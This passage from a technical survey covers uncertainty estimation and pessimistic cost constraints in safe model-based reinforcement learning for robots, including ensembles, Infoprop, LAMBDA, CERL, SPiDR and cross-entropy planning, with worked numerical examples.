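The combined prediction is 0.6 metres. The aleatoric variance is $(0.01+0.01+0.04)/3 = 0.02$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. The epistemic variance is $(0.04+0.01+0.09)/3 \approx 0.047$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. If more braking data moved the three means to 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 metres, the epistemic standard deviation would fall to 0.016 metres, while the aleatoric standard deviation would stay at 0.14 metres.

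An agent can use $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ as the $\sigma$ in its set of plausible models, but it has no theorem that supplies the multiplier $\beta$.

The variance output is an imperfect measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it reflects every error the network makes on its training data, whatever the cause. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, observe that most experiments use deterministic simulators, which have no aleatoric uncertainty. In these simulators, the learned variance mainly marks states that a network of limited size fits badly. The loss does not constrain the variance outside the training data. Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity there, so they confined it to the range it had taken on the training data. This prevents extreme values but does not make the variance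 informative outside that data.

A normal distribution also has only one peak. If a robot's foot either clears a step or catches on it, the best-fitting normal distribution is centred between the two outcomes, on a state that may never occur. Every network in the ensemble can predict this in-between state, and the ensemble then shows little disagreement. *WIMLE*, by Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, trains world models that can represent several separate outcomes, and estimates uncertainty by sampling from an ensemble of them.

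### Other measures of disagreement

Some methods compare the networks' whole distributions instead of only their means. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) lists two options. One is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, from each network to the combined ensemble. The other compares the networks in pairs.

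These measures express the difference between networks' predictions relative to the noise. If two networks predict means 0.2 metres apart, the KL divergence between them is 2 when both predict a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but 0.08 when both predict 0.5 metres. The spread of the means is 0.1 metres in both cases. The relative measure makes sense for generating realistic training data, because a small error hardly matters when the noise is large. The spread of the means is easier to use for keeping clear of a wall, because the agent can compare it directly with the distance to the wall.

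*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2020) scores each simulated transition by how far one network's prediction differs from those of the rest. Its algorithm keeps a fixed share of each batch, choosing the transitions with the lowest scores, and lowers their rewards in proportion to their scores. The ranking works whatever the scale of the scores, but the algorithm keeps the same share even when the model is poor everywhere, so ranking alone is a weak basis for safety.

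### Trajectory sampling

The agent also needs to carry both uncertainties through a rollout. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the algorithm of Chua and colleagues, starts with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At each step, it samples each particle's next state from the distribution that one of the five networks predicts. The spread of the particles represents the uncertainty about the future state.

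Chua and colleagues tested two ways of assigning networks to particles. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network for the whole rollout. TS∞ is the neural-network equivalent of sampling whole functions from a GP, and it preserves errors that repeat from step to step.

Suppose five networks predict that a car will drift sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 centimetres per step, and there is a barrier 30 centimetres to its right. If each particle keeps the same network for 20 steps, the particles end between 40 centimetres left and 40 centimetres right, and one in five hits the barrier. If each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, the drifts mostly cancel, so the final positions have a standard deviation of only 6.3 centimetres and fewer than one particle in 100,000 reaches the barrier. If one of the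 five networks is right about the car, switching hides a real risk of collision.

Keeping each particle on the same network throughout a rollout also lets the agent separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average positions is epistemic. With 20 particles and five networks, the estimate is rough because each average covers only four particles. It still has a quarter of the noise variance, so the averages would differ even if the networks were identical.

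PETS matched strong model-free algorithms with far less data, needing an eighth as many samples as soft actor-critic on a simulated running robot. Probabilistic ensembles did best on three of the four tasks, and a single deterministic network did worst overall. The propagation method made a minor difference. But these experiments measured reward, which PETS averages over the particles. That average can be high even if a few particles hit something, so the results don't show which variant better satisfies a constraint.

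Lutter and colleagues partly dispute the value of the variance output. In their experiments, ensembles of deterministic networks trained to predict several steps ahead matched or beat probabilistic ensembles trained on single steps. For a nearly noise-free robot, the spread of the networks' mean predictions may be the only uncertainty estimate the agent needs.

### Removing the model's own noise

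Another drawback of switching networks, when the rollouts serve as training data, is that each switch adds a random jump that comes from the model rather than the environment. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) shows this on a one-dimensional random walk, where rollouts that switch networks soon spread much more widely than real trajectories. The paper's method, Infoprop, removes the epistemic uncertainty from the simulated states and tracks it separately.

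Infoprop first combines the networks into one estimate of the environment, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise:

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \Big(\frac1M\sum_e \frac{1}{\sigma_e^{2}}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac1M\sum_e \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^{2}}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \frac1M\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2.$$

In the braking example, this gives $\bar\mu = 0.5$ metres, an environment variance of 0.0133 and an epistemic variance of 0.0567.

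It then draws a state $\hat s$ from a randomly chosen network and treats it as a noisy measurement of what the environment would have done. The share of the deviation $\hat s - \bar\mu$ that it credits to the environment is

$$w = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\sigma_\Delta^2},$$

and the next simulated state comes from a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu + w(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-w)\bar\sigma^2$. Here $w = 0.19$. If the network's sample is 0.92 metres, the new mean is only 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.10. When the networks agree perfectly, $w = 1$ and the method accepts the sample unchanged. Under the method's assumptions, the simulated states have mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2$ overall, so the disagreement no longer widens the rollout.

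The remaining variance, $(1-w)\bar\sigma^2$, measures the uncertainty about the corresponding real state. Infoprop converts it to entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. At a resolution of one centimetre, the original three networks lose 5.4 bits of information in this step. If their means were 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, they would lose 2.8 bits.

The algorithm stops a rollout if a single step loses more information than 99% of the recorded transitions do, or if the total loss exceeds 100 times the 1st-percentile loss, a level that only the most predictable transitions achieve. If that level is 0.5 bits, the limit on total loss is 50 bits, and a rollout that loses 2 bits per step reaches it after 25 steps. The algorithm applies both limits to each state coordinate separately and stops the rollout when any coordinate exceeds either limit.

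On a simulated hopping robot, Infoprop ran rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states stayed close to the real data. MBPO's 11-step rollouts contained severe outliers, as did those of a later method capped at 10 steps. On several tasks, the Infoprop agent learned at least as well as the better of these two. On a simulated humanoid, its learning became unstable even though the simulated data remained accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the agent that estimates future reward overfitted. In 2026 they reported that, after 11 minutes of real driving, a small one-wheeled robot trained with Infoprop outperformed a model predictive controller at racing.

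Infoprop assumes that the networks are right on average and that none of them underestimates the noise. The second assumption matters because of the weighting. If the first braking network had overfitted and predicted a standard deviation of 0.01 metres instead of 0.1, the combined estimate would become 0.40 metres with a standard deviation of 0.017, and the other two networks would barely affect it.

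Narrower rollouts also make an agent less cautious about constraints. An Infoprop rollout gives a best estimate of the cost without the epistemic uncertainty, so a safe agent has to account for that uncertainty separately, for example by treating a rollout that stops early as a possible failure.

### How many networks are enough

Ensembles of five networks became the standard choice, and Chua and colleagues found that number sufficient in all their experiments. Lutter and colleagues varied the ensemble size on four simulated tasks, each with a fixed data set of 500 episodes. Ensembles achieved higher reward than single networks, especially when the networks were probabilistic, but the gain beyond five networks was marginal. Averaging predicted reward over even a few networks makes it harder for the planner to exploit one network's optimistic error. The computation needed for training and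 planning grows in proportion to the number of networks, and Lutter and colleagues question whether ensembles would keep their advantage if single networks were given equal computation.

In December 2025, Ni and colleagues used 100 networks for their long rollouts from logged data. Their agent trains across all the networks as possible versions of the environment, so the networks need to be varied enough to represent what the data leave open. They argue that compounding errors in long rollouts amplify any defect in that representation. Smaller ensembles scored lower:

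| Benchmark | 100 networks | 20 networks | 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Robotic hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Maze navigation (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The two findings are compatible. Lutter and colleagues' planner looked between 19 and 125 steps ahead and replanned at least 50 times a second, so it could soon correct for a bad prediction. Ni and colleagues trained a policy on rollouts of several hundred steps, with no new data to reveal prediction errors. The table probably overstates the benefit of larger ensembles, because they tuned the other settings with 100 networks and kept those settings for the smaller ensembles.

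Neither study measured constraint violations, for which the extremes matter more than the average. If the true next state were drawn from the same distribution as the networks' predictions, any one coordinate would fall outside the range of five predictions with probability $2/6$, or 33%, and outside the range of 100 with probability $2/101$, or about 2%. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed predictions is also typically wrong by about a third, compared with 7% for 100. Real networks share their data and design, so the true state will probably fall outside their range more often than this. Adding networks makes the estimate of their spread steadier but doesn't remove errors they all share.

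### Uncertainty in latent world models

An agent that sees through a camera cannot easily predict every pixel. The Dreamer family of agents uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which compresses the history into a latent state with two parts. The recurrent part $h_t$ is a deterministic memory, and the stochastic part $z_t$ is random. At each step,

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \quad\text{or}\quad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

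Unlike $p$, the network $q$ uses the current image $o_t$. Other networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the latent state, and a constrained agent has another to predict the cost. Training penalises reconstruction errors and differences between $p$ and $q$. In a rollout the agent has no future images, so it uses $p$ alone.

The spread of $p$ reflects random events and facts the camera hasn't yet captured, such as whether an obstacle stands around the corner. It doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, so designers have to add a separate estimate of it.

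SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) represents uncertainty as a distribution over the network's weights. Late in training, the algorithm records the weights at regular intervals and fits a normal distribution to them. Each draw from that distribution is a complete world model, and the agent can simulate the same policy in several of them. The constrained agent built by As and colleagues uses SWAG. The method needs only one training run, but all the draws lie near the weights that run reached, so they tend to differ less than separately trained networks.

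An ensemble of latent predictors can be added without changing the world model. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train five extra networks to predict the next latent state that $q$ will produce, and measure the networks' disagreement. This requires much less computation than five complete world models, because there is only one set of image networks. For the same reason, the disagreement cannot reveal the image networks' mistakes. If the compression discards a thin cable on the floor, all five predictors can agree on a latent state without the cable. Berger and colleagues also found that disagreement can fall during long latent rollouts while the real error stays high.

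The third option is an evidential output, with which a single network predicts both uncertainties. In the usual form for continuous quantities, which *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies to estimates of future reward, the network outputs a distribution over possible means and variances. Besides a predicted mean, it has three parameters $\kappa$, $a$ and $b$, which give

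$$\sigma_{\text{al}}^2 = \frac{b}{a-1}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{ep}}^2 = \frac{b}{\kappa\,(a-1)}.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ acts like a count of the observations that support the prediction. With $a = 3$, $b = 0.04$ and $\kappa = 0.43$, the two variances are 0.02 and 0.047, as in the three-network example.

In 2026, *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* introduced MUARL, which adds evidential outputs to *TD-MPC2* (2023), a latent world model that predicts rewards and future values without reconstructing observations. A single pass through the dynamics model estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the planner penalises epistemic uncertainty along with predicted cost. In a simulated car-navigation task, the evidential estimate detected unfamiliar situations markedly better than an ensemble of probabilistic networks.

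That result concerns detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than measuring an error in metres. The data alone cannot determine how an evidential network should divide its uncertainty between noise and epistemic uncertainty, because the likelihood depends on $b$ and $\kappa$ only through $b(1+\kappa)/\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 50$ and $b = 0.13$ fits any observation as well as the values above, but attributes almost all the uncertainty to noise, leaving an epistemic variance of only 0.0013. An extra penalty in the training loss has to determine the split, so the estimate depends partly on how the designer sets that penalty. Nothing constrains $\kappa$ far from the data either, because it is itself an output of the network.

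### Computing cost

A planner that tests 2,500 action sequences with 20 particles over 30 steps needs 1.5 million predictions for each decision. Trajectory sampling with an ensemble needs no more, since each particle uses one network at a time. Measuring disagreement at every step requires predictions from all the networks, for a total of 7.5 million with five networks and 150 million with 100. Graphics processors can run many predictions in parallel, but a robot's onboard computer may be too slow.

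| Method | Computation | What its epistemic estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble | $M$ training runs, and $M$ predictions per step to measure disagreement | How differently separate networks extrapolate |
| Infoprop | As for the ensemble, plus a short calculation per step | Information lost to that disagreement, added up over the rollout |
| SWAG | One training run with stored weights, and a full rollout for each draw | Variation among weights near one solution |
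| Latent predictors | One world model plus $M$ smaller networks | How unfamiliar a latent transition is, leaving out image compression |
| Evidential output | One prediction per step | A learned quantity that depends partly on the training penalty |

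## Pessimistic estimates of cost

Gaussian processes and ensembles estimate the uncertainty of a single prediction, but a budget applies to a policy's total cost over an episode. To be sure of staying within it, the agent should accept a policy only if the cost is acceptable under every plausible model:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

Computing this maximum is rarely possible, so practical methods approximate it in one of three ways. They take the largest cost among a few sampled models, add an uncertainty penalty to the cost of each step, or require the policy's cost to stay within a reduced budget under every sampled model.

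### Searching for the worst model

Every plausible model has the form $f = \mu + \beta\sigma\eta$, where each coordinate of the function $\eta(s,a)$ lies between −1 and 1 and sets the size and direction of the error at that state and action. Finding the worst model means choosing $\eta$ to maximize the cost. This is a second reinforcement learning problem, in which an adversary picks the error at every step.

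There are too many possible models to try them all. Even if a designer divides the states and actions into 100,000 cells and allows only the two extreme errors in each, there are $2^{100{,}000}$ models for one state coordinate. A more efficient search may miss the worst model, in which case the agent would underestimate the worst-case cost. The agent would also have to repeat the search whenever the policy changed, which happens thousands of times during training. Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. both call the exact problem intractable.

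### The largest cost among sampled models

The simplest approximation is to draw a few models, simulate the policy in each, and use the largest total cost. Suppose five models predict costs of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 against a budget of 25. An agent that used the mean, 22, would accept the policy, but a pessimistic agent would reject it because the largest prediction, 28, exceeds the budget.

The largest cost predicted by five models can't exceed the maximum over all plausible models and is usually smaller, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that the real cost is within the limit. If the real system were one more draw from the same distribution, each of the six would be equally likely to have the highest cost, so the real cost would exceed all five predictions with probability 1/6. With 20 models, the probability is 1/21, or just under 5%. As with plans checked against sampled GP functions,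 optimisation makes the real risk higher than these figures.

Adding models also makes the test stricter. The five predictions above have a standard deviation of about 3.8. If predictions are normally distributed with this spread, the largest of five is on average 4.4 above the mean, so a policy typically passes only if its mean prediction is below 20.6. With 20 models, this threshold falls to about 17.9.

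### LAMBDA

In 2022 As and colleagues built this approximation into LAMBDA, a constrained agent that learns from camera images. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, and SWAG supplies five sampled versions of the model's weights. Each training update has four steps:

1. The agent takes recorded sequences of images and infers the latent state at each moment.
2. From each of these states, it simulates the current policy for 15 steps in all five models. Networks called critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow.
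3. It keeps the largest of the five cost estimates and the largest of the five reward estimates, which may come from different models.
4. It changes the policy to increase the estimated reward, with a penalty on the estimated cost. The weight of the penalty rises while the cost estimate is above the budget and falls while it is below.

In LAMBDA, As and colleagues deliberately use the largest reward estimate, which is optimistic. An agent may explore too little if it is only pessimistic, and may try dangerous actions if it is only optimistic. LAMBDA therefore searches for policies that could earn a high reward under some plausible model and would be safe under all the sampled models.

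They tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding obstacles. The robot saw images of 64 by 64 pixels from its own point of view, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Training took one or two million steps, depending on the task. The table gives averages over the six tasks, scaled so that an unconstrained policy-gradient algorithm, PPO, scores 1 in every column:

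| Method | Reward | Evaluation cost above budget | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | 1.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| TRPO with a cost penalty | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| PPO with a cost penalty | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

LAMBDA was the only method to satisfy the constraint on all six tasks at evaluation, with average costs between 9.1 and 23.1. Its lead in reward comes from one task with a four-legged robot, where it scored 5.4 and every other method scored below zero. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and constrained policy optimization averaged 0.98 but exceeded the budget on all five.

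LAMBDA was not safe during training. Its average training cost was about 36 per episode, and it stayed below 25 on only one task. Measured relative to PPO's cost, its cost was slightly higher than that of the two methods with a simple cost penalty. Pessimistic cost estimates could have little effect at first, partly because the weight on the cost started at one millionth, so the agent almost ignored the constraint.

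LAMBDA kept its training cost below 25 only on PointPush1, where it failed to learn to push a box to a goal. A version with no constraint also failed, so caution was not the cause. As et al. suspected that the box was blocking the robot's view of the goal, and LAMBDA solved the task safely when they made the box partly transparent.

On three tasks, LAMBDA earned as much reward as the unconstrained version while staying within the budget. The constraint reduced its reward somewhat on the four-legged task and on PointGoal2, a navigation task with more obstacles.

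In another ablation, As and colleagues kept the world model but replaced the trained policy with a short-horizon planner that rejected unsafe action sequences. The planner did much worse. It had no critics to estimate outcomes beyond its horizon, and it seemed unable to find a goal outside its view, whereas LAMBDA had learned to turn until the goal appeared.

The last ablation averaged the five models' estimates instead of taking the largest. The resulting agent was less safe, earned less reward and failed the button-pressing task. This supports the overall design, but the ablation removes the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. Vignola and colleagues later changed only the constraint. With GP models, an agent that applied the constraint to the mean prediction violated it on both of their simulated tasks, while one that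 applied it to every sampled model did not.

### Staying within the budget during training

LAMBDA's penalty becomes stronger only after the estimated cost has exceeded the budget. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, proposed a method called CERL that acts earlier. It again uses the largest cost among sampled models, but the models come from an ensemble, and the policy maximises

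$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\!\Big(d - \max_m J_c(\pi, f^m)\Big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the pessimistic cost approaches the budget, which makes it a barrier. With $\eta = 1$ and a budget of 25, a small increase in cost is worthwhile at a cost of 15 only if it adds at least 0.1 units of reward per unit of cost. The required reward rises to 1 unit at a cost of 24 and 10 units at 24.9. The optimiser also takes smaller steps near the barrier so that no single update jumps across it.

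As and colleagues compared CERL with LAMBDA and constrained policy optimization on three Safety Gym tasks, to which they added obstacles. CERL was the only method that stayed within the budget throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to satisfy the constraint. CERL finished with slightly less reward than LAMBDA on one task and was safer on all three.

They say the barrier played a crucial part in this result, but they changed both the uncertainty estimate and the optimiser, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The barrier's guarantee requires a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradient estimates. These conditions are so hard to satisfy, according to As and colleagues, that a theoretical guarantee is practically impossible.

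### A charge for uncertainty at every step

The second approximation needs only one model. The agent simulates the mean prediction $\mu$ and adds $\lambda\|\sigma(s,a)\|$ to the cost of every step, where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the vector of standard deviations of the state coordinates. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the total cost is at least as high as the policy's cost under any plausible model.

To see why, let $V_f(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards when the dynamics are $f$. Start with a trajectory that follows $f$ throughout, and replace $f$ with $\mu$ in the first step, then in the second, and so on. Each replacement changes the expected cost by the difference between two possible next states, and these differences add up to

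$$J_c(\pi,f) - J_c(\pi,\mu) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t+1}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[V_f(f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t) - V_f(\mu(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t)\big].$$

If no step costs more than $C_{\max}$, then $V_f$ lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. Two next states whose means are a distance $x$ apart then have overlapping distributions, and the expected value of $V_f$ differs between them by at most $x/\sigma_w$ times its largest possible value. For a plausible model, $x$ is at most $\beta\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|$. Therefore

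$$J_c(\pi,f) \le \mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t\ge0} \gamma^t\big[c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{C_{\max}\,\beta}{\sigma_w}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected cost in a single model, so standard learning algorithms can estimate it. Wendl and colleagues use a penalty of this kind to judge when their agent must switch to its fallback policy. Their value of $\lambda$ has an additional factor of $1+\sqrt{d_x}$, which equals 3 when the state has four coordinates. Vignola and colleagues derive the same expression for undiscounted episodes of $T$ steps, with $T$ in place of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

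As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\lambda$ grows without limit, and the agent also adds up the penalty over more steps. The table takes $C_{\max}=1$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma_w=0.1$ and a constant $\|\sigma\|$ of 0.001:

| $\gamma$ | $\lambda$ | Total penalty | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 180 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,980 | 198 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 19,980 | 19,980 | 1,000 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound already exceeds the highest cost any policy could have, although the model's uncertainty is a hundred times smaller than the noise. The total grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in the simulation lemma.

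The bound is this loose because it allows future cost to jump from zero to its maximum between neighbouring states. If $V_f$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance, $\lambda = \gamma L_V\beta$ is enough. With $L_V = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda$ falls from 1,980 to 19.8, and the total penalty in the table's example falls from 198 to about 2. But $L_V$ depends on the real system's future costs, which the agent doesn't know, and it can be very large near contacts. In practice designers choose $\lambda$ by experiment, and the guarantee doesn't necessarily hold for a tuned value.

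### From simulators to real robots

Penalising uncertainty also helps an agent that trains only in simulation. A common technique, domain randomisation, trains the policy in many simulators with different values for properties such as mass, friction and motor strength. The policy has to meet the budget only on average across the simulators, so it may still break the constraint in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves this with a small example.

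In one version of the example, an agent makes a single choice that can lead to a state with a reward and a cost of 1 at every later step. In every simulator, a bold action reaches this state with probability 0.6 and a cautious action with probability 0.5. In reality the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 5.4, the bold action exactly meets the budget in simulation, so the agent takes it, but its real cost is 6.3. Averaging over simulators can't reveal the problem because they all underestimate the probability of reaching the state by 0.1.

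SPiDR penalizes disagreement among simulators. While the policy runs in one simulator, at least two others predict the next state from the same state and action. The algorithm sums the variances of these predictions over all state coordinates and adds $\lambda$ times the sum to the cost. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

The theory behind SPiDR uses a smoothness bound like the one above, with the true distance between simulator and reality in place of $\beta\|\sigma\|$. When SPiDR converts the bound into a cost per step, it keeps a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the discounted sum already supplies. This makes the theoretical penalty 100 times larger than necessary at $\gamma = 0.99$ but doesn't affect safety.

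Disagreement among simulators can replace the unknown distance to reality only under the further assumptions that the real dynamics are close to the simulators' average and that the simulators' predictions always vary by some minimum amount. If the simulators all predicted the same next state, the penalty would be zero no matter how wrong that prediction was.

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint came close to the end of its range. SPiDR met the constraint on both machines, while ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly violated it on both machines. SPiDR's cautious policy also earned more reward on the car, because the faster policies often overshot the target, and the two methods earned similar rewards on the Go1. RAMU, a robust learning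 method, followed commands in only 12% of its Go1 trials and fell in the rest, but it had trained in a single simulator without randomisation.

On the real car, As and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, training with a smaller budget instead of a penalty. This reduced the cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a training budget of zero, because the learning algorithm then failed to find a policy that met the budget. A smaller budget also restricts the agent equally everywhere, while the disagreement penalty applies mainly where the simulators are unreliable. For a pole balancing on a cart, for example, disagreement was highest near the upright position, where a small push can tip the pole either way. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary domain randomisation safe either.

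On three simulated tasks, SPiDR stayed within the budget whenever it used predictions from at least eight simulators. Using up to 32 simulators slowed training only slightly.

As and colleagues describe SPiDR as safe on first contact with the real system, but the first deployment is safe only if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough. They recommend measuring the typical disagreement in simulation and choosing a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the cost itself. The engineer then tests the largest value on the real robot and lowers it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The later, less cautious policies are therefore chosen using results from real trials.

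### A smaller budget for every sampled model

The third approximation returns to sampled models but accounts for the gap between them and reality. Suppose one of the sampled models is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics in each of the $d_x$ state coordinates, at every state and action. The two next states are then at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$ apart. In an episode of $T$ steps the remaining cost never exceeds $T C_{\max}$, so by the same reasoning as for the penalty, the error in one step changes the expected cost by at most $T C_{\max}\,\zeta\sqrt{d_x}/\sigma_w$. Over $T$ steps this adds up to

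$$\Delta_\zeta = \frac{\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

The agent cannot identify the close sample, so Vignola and colleagues require $J_c(\pi,f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta$ for every sample. The real cost is then at most $d - \Delta_\zeta + \Delta_\zeta = d$.

Take $\zeta = 0.0001$, four state coordinates, 100 steps, $C_{\max}=1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$. The margin is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 2 \times 10{,}000}{0.1} = 20,$$

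which leaves 5 of a budget of 25. Doubling the length of the episode would raise the margin to 80, more than three times the whole budget.

A smaller $\zeta$ reduces the margin but requires more samples. For models drawn from a GP, one of $M$ samples is close enough with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)},$$

where $B$ is the norm limit from the GP error bound and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean GP stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. If the GP's standard deviation is 1, the probability of being within 0.0001 of zero at even one input is about 0.00008. With $B = 1$, four coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$, this alone implies more than $5 \times 10^{17}$ samples, and staying close to zero everywhere is harder still. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can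 be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 in their GP experiments and five networks in their ensembles, so those experiments fall outside the guarantee.

The theorem still improves on taking the largest of several costs. The 1/6 calculation assumes that the real dynamics are a random draw from the agent's own distribution, but the theorem, like the GP error bound, does not. The theorem also makes explicit that the sampling has to produce at least one model close to reality.

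### The price of conservatism

A pessimistic agent may reject the better of two policies because that policy's cost is more uncertain. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 100 at a true cost of 15, and a detour earns 70 at a true cost of 20. The agent's models predict both costs correctly on average, but with a standard deviation of 10 for the shortcut and 3 for the detour. If the agent uses the largest of five predictions as its estimate, it typically estimates a cost of about 26.6 for the shortcut and 23.5 for the detour. With a budget of 25, it takes the detour, which has a lower reward and a higher true cost. It then collects data about the detour and remains just as uncertain about the shortcut.

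The theoretical worst case makes this problem more severe because it allows the model's error to increase the danger at every step, and to switch direction abruptly between neighbouring states if that does more harm. Real dynamics rarely behave this way. Vignola and colleagues criticise earlier methods for tightening the constraint too conservatively, although their own theoretical margin can also use up most of a budget.

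A very small budget can make the problem unsolvable. If $d = 0$ and the agent adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost at every step, even a perfectly safe policy has a positive penalised cost as long as $\sigma$ is above zero. No policy can then satisfy the constraint, however much data the agent has.

In the experiments the loss of reward was usually modest, but these methods were less pessimistic than their theories require. LAMBDA uses five samples, and SPiDR lowers its penalty until the real cost approaches the budget. The right amount of pessimism depends on the size of the model's error. In a pole-balancing task, As and colleagues varied the range of simulated motor strengths and found one value of $\lambda$ that kept SPiDR safe in every case, though it lost some reward. An engineer who knows the range is narrow could use a smaller value.

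### When the real system is outside the set

All three approximations need the agent's uncertainty to cover the real system. In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues call this assumption crucial, and in the CERL paper they say it is hard to verify in many real applications. A handful of sampled networks will not contain the exact dynamics, so the assumption can only mean that at least one of them predicts a cost for the policy at least as high as the real one.

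This condition fails when the models share an error. If a car's training data contain no skids, the five models could predict costs of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 24 for a fast corner whose real cost is 60. Even the largest prediction would be within the budget. An uncertainty penalty would also be too small, because models with the same error make similar predictions.

Pessimism can sometimes work even when every training model omits the same effect. In SPiDR's simulated car task, none of the training simulators modelled the forces between tyre and road, while the test simulator did. SPiDR was the only one of four methods to satisfy the constraint. Its penalty made the car drive more cautiously where the training simulators, which varied in throttle and other settings, gave different predictions. This caution was apparently enough to protect the car from the tyre forces as well. The penalty would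 not have given this protection if the simulators' predictions had all been the same.

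## Planning action sequences with neural-network models

LAMBDA, CERL and SPiDR apply pessimism while they train a policy, which then acts without using the model. An agent can instead use the model to plan before every action, as SafeMPC does with Gaussian processes. A neural-network model doesn't come with error bounds that a planner could turn into ellipsoids, but it can simulate thousands of action sequences quickly. Most planners for such models therefore sample sequences, simulate them and keep those with the best simulated outcomes.

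### The cross-entropy method

The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method. It keeps a normal distribution for each action in the plan and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences from the distributions.
2. Roll out each sequence in the model and add up the predicted reward and cost.
3. Discard the sequences whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.
4. Keep the remaining sequences with the highest reward, called the elites, and set the means and standard deviations to those of the elites.

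After a few rounds the distributions narrow around a good plan, and the agent executes its first action.

Suppose an agent only has to choose a speed, and the model predicts a collision above 4 m/s. It draws ten speeds from a distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and four are safe: 3.8, 3.5, 2.9 and 2.1. If the two fastest safe speeds are the elites, the new mean is 3.65 and the new standard deviation is 0.15. The next round searches just below the limit, where a small error in the model is enough to cause a collision.

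Averaging the elites can also produce an unsafe plan. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight into it. An agent avoids this by executing the best sequence it has simulated instead of the mean.

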